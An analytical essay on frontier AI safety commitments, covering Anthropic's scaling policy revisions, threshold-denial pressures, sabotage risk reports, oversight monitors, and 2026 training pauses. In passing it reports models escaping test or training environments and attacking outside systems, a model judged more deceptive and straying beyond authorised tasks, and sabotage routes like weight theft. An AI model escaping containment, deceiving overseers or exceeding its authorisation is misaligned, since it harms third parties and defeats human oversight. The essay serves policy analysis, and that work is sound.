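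| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, perhaps more, and probably an affirmative case |

A model would reach Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold if two years of growth in effective compute, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, happened or looked set to happen in one. Anthropic estimated that over that period the computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 2.8 a year, and improvements after the main training run multiplied it by roughly 3. Together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year. Two years at that rate is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

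By this point, Anthropic had described the capabilities fairly well but had hardly described most of the ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the May version, committed the company to describing the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. A description finished just before that deadline would leave enough time for a safeguard the company can assemble in a few weeks, but far too little for one that needs years of planning.

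Eight days after that version took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had once promised to define ASL-4 by then. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later added that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those thresholds.

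Both sides had a point. Anthropic changed the rule before the release, through its normal process, and recorded the change in its changelog. Its stated reason is also plausible, since AI R&D-4 turned out to need ASL-3 security plus one new document rather than a complete new level. But Anthropic had written the promise for this situation, and withdrew it about seven weeks before releasing the first model it treated as ASL-3.

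Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic "never clearly defined" its ASL-4 standards before it removed them in February 2026. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wrote that it could not yet say in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be needed.

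### Long shots and small steps

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that as he watched Anthropic try to prepare for ASL-4, the urgency and focus of the ASL-3 effort were gone and the goals felt "daunting and abstract". He thought the company had two basic choices. It could throw "Hail Marys", long-shot projects that might produce a very strong safeguard but would probably waste a lot of money and effort. Or it could improve its security gradually and hope that slower AI progress or a pause imposed by governments would keep it from having to meet the requirements soon.

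He saw no plausible way to have security that could withstand state attackers in time without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either on its own.

This seems to support the critics strongly, but the distance of the thresholds can't be the whole explanation. By early 2026, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were perhaps two years away, about as close as ASL-3 had been when the company began its successful push against jailbreaks, yet the company lacked the same urgency. The thresholds were near enough to motivate work, but the staff no longer believed the work could succeed.

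The harm from the threshold being distant probably happened earlier. In 2023 Anthropic knew that ASL-4 security would take years, so by the reasoning in the worked examples it had a reason to start at once. It spent the next two years on ASL-3, which was due first and had concrete requirements. That order was reasonable for a young company with a small security team, but it meant that ASL-4 security, which has a very long lead time, still had no clear specification when its deadline approached.

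### The pressure to deny a threshold

Karnofsky's other complaint is that the policy made honest assessment harder. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally. He expected this to be extremely damaging to the company and of little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked these capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

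A hypothetical example shows how this incentive works. Suppose a declaration leads to a pause that costs the company 100. If the model has crossed the threshold and the company says nothing, the company loses 20 through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and the public loses 500. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the company's expected loss from silence is 20*p*. That is less than 100 even if the company is certain the model has crossed it, so a company that considered only its own losses would never declare. If it also counted the public's losses, it would declare once 520*p* exceeded 100, meaning once *p* was above about 19 per cent.

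If the safeguard is ready and switching it on costs only 1, even the selfish company should declare as soon as *p* passes 5 per cent. Anthropic's behaviour in May 2025 fits this pattern. It had working biology filters, so it could treat Claude Opus 4 as dangerous without waiting for proof. A company with no safeguard ready is under the most pressure to decide that it doesn't need one.

Unselfish employees can feel this pressure too. An employee who cares a great deal about safety, but agrees with Karnofsky that one developer pausing alone would achieve little, has a reason to hope that the tests come out negative.

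Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic has made any unreasonable calls. But he was arguing for a policy without the pause, and saying that the pause distorted judgment helps his argument. Williams and Freund present the same point as part of Anthropic's reasoning, so they don't offer separate evidence for it.

The best outside evidence concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic judged in February 2026 to be below AI R&D-4. The model had done so well on most of the company's automated tests that they could no longer rule the capability out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, asking whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey and found several features that could make the model look less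 capable than it was:

- The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, and its opening told staff that their answers would be a main input for ruling that level in or out.
- The table containing the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- Five people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, but it did not do the same with people whose answers implied low risk.

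Following up only with people who answered "likely" is a serious flaw, even if every conversation is friendly. People who had misread the question could correct a "likely" but would not be contacted about an "unlikely", so the number of worrying answers could fall but not rise. Anthropic reported afterwards that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. This participant had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up.

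The lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was also very broad. Sixteen people who each saw a 40 per cent chance would have given the same answer as sixteen who each saw a 1 per cent chance. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, using more neutral wording and surveying more people.

METR found no sign that the follow-up messages had strongly pressured anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it based that view largely on its own tests of the model, and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, which if anything makes the criticism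 more convincing.

So Karnofsky's statement that the company made no unreasonable call holds up in this case, at least for the answer Anthropic reached, though its process for reaching that answer was weaker. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi similarly thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its system for making such decisions "has broken down". He added that every other company's system was worse.

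The survey isn't a clean test of the incentive Karnofsky describes, because less was at stake. A model at AI R&D-4 needed security that Anthropic already had and an affirmative case, and Anthropic had already promised a sabotage report for this model, so reaching the threshold wouldn't have led to a long pause. The slanted questions may have come from haste or inexperience with surveys. But if a survey can lean towards the convenient answer even when the inconvenient one would have had fairly minor consequences for the company, judgments about CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 need more protection from bias than this survey had.

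METR also argued that the threshold could miss much of the danger it was meant to cover, because AI could speed up research enormously without replacing researchers entirely. For instance, models might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the direction. A company could then truthfully report that it had not reached full automation, despite facing much of the same danger.

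### Work that distant thresholds did prompt

Even distant thresholds led researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind to do a fair amount of work, mostly on how to show that a model is safe.

In late 2024, one of Anthropic's researchers published three sketches of what a safety case for an ASL-4 model might contain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. One sketch relied on examining the model's internal workings, one on restricting and monitoring what the model could do, and one on showing that its training had given it no incentive to cause harm. The sketches are clearly linked to Anthropic's policy, since they took their subject directly from it. However, they were not an official plan, and the researcher said none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

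The next product, in October 2025, was much more substantial. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out a complicated plan without somebody noticing.

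Nobody required this report. Anthropic (2025) explains in the opening note that Opus 4 had not crossed the AI research threshold, so the report was not yet "load-bearing" under the policy. Bowman and colleagues describe the work as practice for obligations the policy might later impose. This is the clearest case of a developer preparing for a trigger before reaching it and giving the trigger as the reason, as advocates had predicted.

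The practice was useful because the task turned out to be slow. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, reports that the 60-page document took about six months, even though his team had already been working on related projects. Most of that time went on finding out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. The team had to gather this information from hundreds of people.

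Their original plan also failed. They had hoped to argue separately that the model couldn't carry out catastrophic sabotage, that it had no inclination to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. Bowman found none of these arguments good enough on its own. Without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". The team couldn't rule out rare lapses in a model's behaviour, and no leading company had all the monitoring it would need. The team instead identified nine ways sabotage could begin, such as a model tampering with safety research or stealing its own weights, and argued in detail that each was unlikely.

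The report also changed what Anthropic did. The team discovered that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the nine pathways. Bowman and colleagues say the work supported changes to how the company trains its models, intended to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. An internal team and METR reviewed the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of the kind of outside scrutiny that Anthropic might need at the threshold.

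Starting early helped Anthropic publish sooner. In late November 2025, it promised such a report for each more capable model. If it had only then begun learning how to write one, and had again needed six months, it would have finished around May 2026. Instead, it published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, within days of the model's system card, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). METR (2026) reviewed that report too.

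It is harder to say how much of this the policy caused. Bowman said in November 2025 that his team had been working on safety cases of this kind for more than two years, so the work began at about the time of the first policy. The policy may have prompted the work, or the same people may have wanted to do both. The policy very probably influenced the form of the pilot, which was modelled on the affirmative case that the policy described.

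Bowman's experience also partly supports the critics. His team had written detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models, and he says working with a real model changed their focus "quite dramatically". Some of the early effort had gone into arguments that didn't hold up when applied to an actual company's computers and staff. He still advises other developers to start very early, and to try to write an acceptable report now if they will need a good one in a year or two.

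Google DeepMind is a second, less certain example. In February 2025 it added two levels for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. At the first level, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. At the second, the company can't rule this out even when an automated monitor reads the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind proposed such a monitor for the first level and left safeguards for the second to future research, much as Anthropic had done with ASL-4.

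Research on both the tests and the monitor followed within months. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company published sixteen tests of whether a model can reason about its own situation and get round oversight. They explained how a developer could use poor scores in a safety case, and found no worrying scores among the leading models of the time. In July, Scott Emmons and colleagues published evidence that models find it hard to hide their intentions from a monitor when a task forces them to reason at length in writing. The research clearly serves the framework, since Google DeepMind used the tests to judge its Gemini 2.5 models against the new levels. But the company had already published tests of models' ability to reason about themselves in March 2024, two months before it had any framework. The levels probably did less to start this research than to give it a purpose and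 a rough deadline.

### Distance, clarity and feasibility

The table sets the higher thresholds beside the ASL-3 cases.

| Safeguard | How far off the trigger seemed | Was the requirement clear? | Could the company meet it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filters | One or two years, in 2023 | Fairly clear | Yes | Anthropic built them in time |
| ASL-3 security | One or two years, in 2023 | No, staff read it in two ways | Only on the easier reading | Anthropic added many controls and adopted the easier reading |
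| Affirmative case for AI R&D-4 | Uncertain in early 2025, close by February 2026 | Fairly clear, with a list of contents | Yes, at least for the models of 2025 | Anthropic wrote a pilot before it needed one |
| ASL-4 security | Two levels away in 2023, perhaps two years in 2026 | Clear about the attacker, vague about the measures | Not in the time available | Anthropic made small improvements and dropped the requirement |

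Four cases, three of them from the same two years at one company, are limited evidence, but the feasibility of the safeguard matches the results better than the distance of the threshold does. The affirmative case is the most informative row, because its trigger was some way off and Anthropic prepared anyway. A small team could write the document with the evidence it had, and an imperfect first version was still useful. By contrast, partial progress towards state-proof security would improve the company's defences but would not let it say that it had met the standard.

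Karnofsky drew his rule that a target should be "ambitious but achievable" from much the same cases. He counts the jailbreak goal as both ambitious and achievable, and ASL-3 security as only one or the other, depending on how one reads it. The goals for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were "not close to achievable". He leaves AI R&D-4 out of this comparison, although it supports his case and he co-wrote the pilot report.

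He attributes the problem to how he and others chose the goals. They asked what would keep the risk low at each level of capability, and wrote down the answer without asking whether a company could do it. He now says a goal should also be "robustly beneficial", so that the company won't regret the effort if the threat develops differently.

This is good advice for getting a company to do the work, and it should also reduce the pressure to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, since admitting the danger is easier when the safeguard is achievable. But the original ASL-4 requirement was an estimate of what it would take to make a dangerous model safe, while an achievable target is an estimate of what the staff can finish. When the danger calls for more than that, the company can meet every one of its goals and still be unable to protect the model from a determined state.

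Anthropic might have avoided some of this by dividing ASL-4 into smaller pieces in 2023, when it already suspected that the security would take years. The first piece could have been something useful on its own, such as one isolated system for its most sensitive work. The security team could then have started on it while the trigger was still far away.

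## Whether a promise that can be rewritten still exerts pressure

Anthropic dropped its requirement for ASL-4 security before the requirement took effect. Any voluntary policy can end this way, because the company that makes the promise can also change it. If staff expect their leaders to change a promise once it becomes burdensome, they have less reason to do the work that would let the company keep it.

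### Why people have to believe the promise

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat or promise influences people only if they expect its maker to carry it out, and that they will doubt this if carrying it out would hurt the maker when the time comes. A general can therefore strengthen his position by burning the bridge behind his army, because his vow to hold his ground is easier to believe once he cannot retreat.

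Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same problem in government policy. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the sensible choice, and people who foresee this build anyway. The announcement fails even if the government meant it. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

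In an if-then commitment, a company's leaders promise to pause if a model reaches a threshold before a safeguard is ready, while its engineers and managers decide how hard to work on the safeguard now. If these staff expect the leaders to go ahead with an expensive new model regardless, they may put the safeguard off. The safeguard is then barely started when the model reaches the threshold, and the pause would be so long that the leaders do go ahead.

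But if a company rewrites its promise, employees may resign, and customers and regulators may trust it less. A company that reaches the threshold without its safeguard will weigh these consequences against those of pausing, and choose whichever option harms it less.

The first worked example shows how this changes the incentive. The company was equally likely to reach the threshold at any time from month 12 to month 36, and the safeguard took 18 months to build. Suppose rewriting the promise would hurt the company as much as a six-month pause. The company will then accept any pause shorter than six months and rewrite the promise to avoid a longer one.

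If work starts in month 6, the safeguard is ready in month 24, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the threshold arrives first. The pause could then last up to 12 months. In half of those cases it is shorter than six months, and the company waits three months on average. In the other half, the company rewrites the promise and loses the equivalent of six months. The average loss when the threshold arrives first is therefore 4.5 months, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 months.

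| Work starts | Expected loss if the company can't rewrite | If rewriting hurts as much as a six-month pause | If rewriting hurts as much as a one-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.75 months | 0.75 months | 0.23 months |
| Month 6 | 3 months | 2.25 months | 0.48 months |
| Month 12 | 6.75 months | 3.75 months | 0.73 months |

A company that puts the work off for six months loses 2.25 months if its promise is unbreakable, 1.5 months if the promise is painful to rewrite, and a quarter of a month if it is easy to rewrite. The 1.5-month loss is still a fair reason to start. A promise can therefore exert pressure even if everyone knows that the company would break it rather than accept a very long pause. The pressure depends on how much breaking the promise would hurt the company, and an escape clause makes it hurt less because a company that uses one can say that it has kept its word.

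### How Anthropic's escape clause widened

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the beginning, and Williams and Freund trace how it changed. In the first version, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example given was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic's own AI would help prevent it. A competitor's release of a slightly better chatbot would hardly have met that standard.

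The second version no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In return, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. Since the leading companies are usually only months apart, an ordinary rival with weaker security could have met this condition as soon as companies neared the higher thresholds.

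Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle. The clause that made them conditional was in a footnote, though, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

METR had wanted companies to announce, when they used such a clause, that their own work was no longer safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he would now tone that language down. That wording was based on the assumption that tests would show clearly when a model had become dangerous. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither make a good case that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Under METR's wording, a company in that position would have to declare an emergency on evidence that most people would find weak.

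Anthropic never used its clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed to use the clause, but concluded that this would probably be worse than changing the policy. He thought that nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn they could scrap such commitments as soon as the commitments became inconvenient.

### The February 2026 revision

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version leaves that sentence out. It also moves the most demanding safeguards, including security against state attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will "strive to advance".

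Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if its rivals had weaker ones, whereas under the new policy Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever anyone else does, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. But Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unilateral promises.

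Anthropic mainly argued that a careful company that pauses while others continue will fall behind and be less able to do safety research or influence anyone. The company replaced the pause clause with regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. If it goes ahead with a model partly because competitors' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve that risk report.

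Habryka was among the angriest critics. In his comment on Karnofsky's post, he writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been asking whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He says employees, including the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, answered that this policy, unlike the earlier promise, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

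He accepts that the text always allowed revisions, but he complains that employees often dismissed or insulted people who predicted one, and he calls the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He exempts Karnofsky, whose statements he found clear and consistent.

Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic could not go back on its commitments, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he rejects the idea that loosening a promise is dishonourable in itself, and wants people to judge each change on its merits. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat every promise as permanent.

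He also thinks rigid promises can make a company less safe. The extra work often falls to the people who care most about safety, and may take them away from more important work. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. A burdensome rule that achieves little can also turn colleagues against safety work in general. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and a company that has fixed its safeguards years in advance can't easily shift its effort to where it would do the most good.

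Karnofsky's arguments against pausing alone are more disputable. He expects that in the politics of early 2026, a company that paused to raise the alarm would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that a company has the most credibility in proposing that everyone slow down when it is in the lead. That may be right, but the leader also has the most to lose by proposing it, and a company can use this reasoning to put off a pause for as long as it is ahead. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he has written down privately, but he doesn't trust himself to turn them into a rule.

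Williams and Freund first disliked the revision and later came to see it more favourably, but they still think dropping the pause clause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A report that the risk is too high, with a justification for going ahead, won't provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

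Their view improved on closer study, mainly because they value the new roadmap and risk reports and think these help make up for the lost clause. They also compared Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the clause and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the clause and used the escape route, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the clause, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the third, because they would rather see a company admit its limits than keep a promise it won't follow, and they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But the new policy doesn't remove the temptation they see in the second option, since Anthropic may still justify a release by arguing that its model adds little risk. They would have liked more promises that Anthropic could certainly keep,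 such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, and they think a company that blames its rivals' behaviour should push harder for regulation.

Neither side can show how many people inside Anthropic believed the company would pause, but Karnofsky's account suggests that some thought it might. He described pressure to judge models to be below the higher thresholds, and nobody would have felt that pressure if everyone had expected the company to ignore its policy. So the promise still had some force in early 2026, though part of its effect was to distort the tests.

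Rewriting also took considerable effort. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year. He says that "we can revise anytime" isn't remotely an accurate description. The commercial cost seems to have been much smaller. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The company went public in November. Anthropic may have lost some trust, and perhaps some recruits, but other companies could reasonably conclude that customers would not punish them for a similar change.

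### The test of 2026

Karnofsky also wrote in his February post that he did not believe any frontier company would "actually unilaterally pause or slow AI development (by a significant amount)" because of a policy like this. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed training or withheld models several times. A delay counts against his prediction only if it was significant and the company made it because of its policy.

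The clearest case began on the night of 6 August. After a few days of testing Astra, one of its upcoming models, OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal alone. OpenAI had placed all its earlier models at least one level lower.

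Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI now isolated Astra's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and halted any work on it that fell short of these controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. A preset threshold thus led OpenAI to hold back its own model, only weeks after the Future of Life Institute had listed the company among those that had weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

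On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some of this work had already resumed, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Astra was only one reason. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of those risks".

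*OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, describes the monitoring system OpenAI was building in the meantime. New classifiers check every token a model produces during training and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the system would need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

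So the threshold held OpenAI back, but it led the company to finish the safeguards only once the trigger arrived. OpenAI had known for sixteen months that a Critical model would need them during development. One explanation is that it neglected the work. Another is that much of the work took only weeks, in which case waiting had little downside and is what we would expect from the worked examples.

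It is also hard to say how much the threshold delayed OpenAI. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. By 11 September, five weeks after the first warning, it had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI might have needed some of that time anyway. When the training pause became public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the pause would affect releases further in the future and that he still expected a new model soon.

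刘 reports that some people online suspected the pause was marketing, or a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. But the pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI, whose investors were disappointed with its growth and whose quarterly operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. A company in that position has good reason to release its next model quickly, and also to want an excuse if the model is late.

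In August, Altman promised to "act unilaterally" until the whole field agreed on safety standards. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September, Altman had told a staff meeting about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, although agreement might be difficult to reach.

OpenAI's next pause was instead a response to an accident and involved no capability threshold. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model got out of a restricted training environment by exploiting a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

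During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The rule would apply unconditionally to every large run from the start, so nobody would have to forecast a threshold or argue about whether a model had crossed it.

On the same day, 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Here OpenAI did apply a standard for the model's behaviour, but the reports don't mention a capability threshold. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

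Anthropic acted last, nine months after dropping its pause clause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and work on alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

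| 2026 | What the company did | How long | What prompted it | Did a preset capability threshold trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI halted work on Astra that lacked stronger controls | Until the controls were in place | Results of cyberattack tests | Yes |
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Astra's results and the attack on Hugging Face | In part |
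| 20 September | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | No |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, as far as is known | Poor results in alignment tests | None reported |
| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | A wish to improve security and alignment | None reported |
| November | Anthropic held back general releases | Until its misuse filters improve | The state of the filters | None reported |

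Whether these delays were significant depends on what one measures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, regards six weeks as very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

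The figure is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the later run will benefit from whatever they find. On this estimate, six weeks without pretraining set dangerous capabilities back by about 5 to 7 per cent of that time. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it for every new model while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

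Both assessments can be right, because a delay can give a security team the six more weeks it needs even if the world gains only a few days. But if the delay sets research back so little, it probably also hurts Anthropic less than Amodei suggests, and accepting it is then weaker evidence that a company would accept a more damaging delay.

Karnofsky's prediction that no company would slow down significantly was therefore partly wrong. OpenAI did slow down on its own because of its framework, but only for a matter of weeks, which may not count as significant. None of the other delays clearly followed from a preset threshold. Together, these other delays show that companies will stop when something has just gone wrong or their leaders are worried, whether or not they have a pause clause.

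That is good for safety, but it gives less support to the argument about early work. An engineer in 2024 could not have planned for a delay that Amodei would announce in November 2026. Delays like this give a company time to finish safeguards that are already late. They could still affect later work somewhat if staff come to expect that their leaders will hold back a model whose safeguards aren't ready. The company's record, which nobody could rewrite, would then serve the same purpose as a written promise.

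### Deadlines for cleaner cars

A law is harder to rewrite than a company policy, and governments have sometimes passed laws that require technology that doesn't exist yet. The best-known example, the American Clean Air Act of 1970, required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than 1970 models. Cars of the 1976 model year had to emit 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models.

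No company was mass-producing a car that could do this. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main author, argued that Congress should first decide what public health required, whether or not it seemed technically feasible. Anthropic set its higher safety levels in the same way, by asking what would keep the risk low. The law differed in its penalty, since a manufacturer could owe up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules, more than twice the price of an ordinary new car.

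The fine was so large that it was hard to believe it would be enforced. Enforcing it against General Motors or Ford would have meant closing factories that employed hundreds of thousands of people. Congress therefore included an escape clause that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the deadline by one year if the company showed that it had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available, and if the delay was in the public interest.

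The carmakers applied for the extra year in 1972, and the agency refused. In February 1973 a federal appeals court told it to reconsider, partly because a mistaken refusal could do great economic damage. The agency granted the extra year in April, but it set interim limits for 1975, with tighter ones in California. These were strict enough that most manufacturers turned to catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases.

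A General Motors executive had warned that fitting converters to all its 1975 cars might halt production, but about 85 per cent of new cars sold in the United States that year had one. Lead ruins the converters, so the EPA also had to make petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. Much like Anthropic's biology filters, the converters were useless until several groups of people had done their part.

The law's full targets took much longer.

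| Pollutant | Limit in the original rules | Interim national limit for 1975 cars | When the original limit applied nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile by 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile by 1975 | 15 | 1981, with some exemptions |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile by 1976 | 3.1 | From 1994 |

The original limits required a 90 per cent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, so the starting points were about 4.1 and 34 grams. The interim limits still required cuts of about 63 and 56 per cent. The government postponed the full cuts again in 1974 and 1975. By the summer of 1977 the carmakers, betting that nobody would shut down their industry, were about to start building 1978 models that would have been illegal. Congress relaxed the limits in August.

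The economist Dennis Yao explained why firms behave this way in *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control* (1988). The regulator can't see how much an industry could achieve if it tried, so it judges by results. It concludes that it can ask for more when the industry succeeds, and suspects that it has asked for too much when the industry fails. An industry that understands this has a reason to do less research than it could.

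An example with invented numbers shows how large the penalty must be. Suppose meeting a standard costs an industry 200, including the cost of the stricter standard that will follow, while failing and getting an extension costs 50. The industry is then better off by 150 if it fails. It will try its hardest to meet the standard only if it expects the government to collect a penalty of more than 150.

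Competition makes it harder for companies to keep claiming that they can't meet a requirement. In 1964 California approved four pollution-control devices from outside suppliers, which meant new cars would need such equipment. The carmakers had said they couldn't be ready before the 1967 models, but they then met the requirement for 1966 with their own designs. In 1969 they settled a federal lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Honda later showed that its new engine could meet the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which made it harder for the American companies to call the limits impossible.

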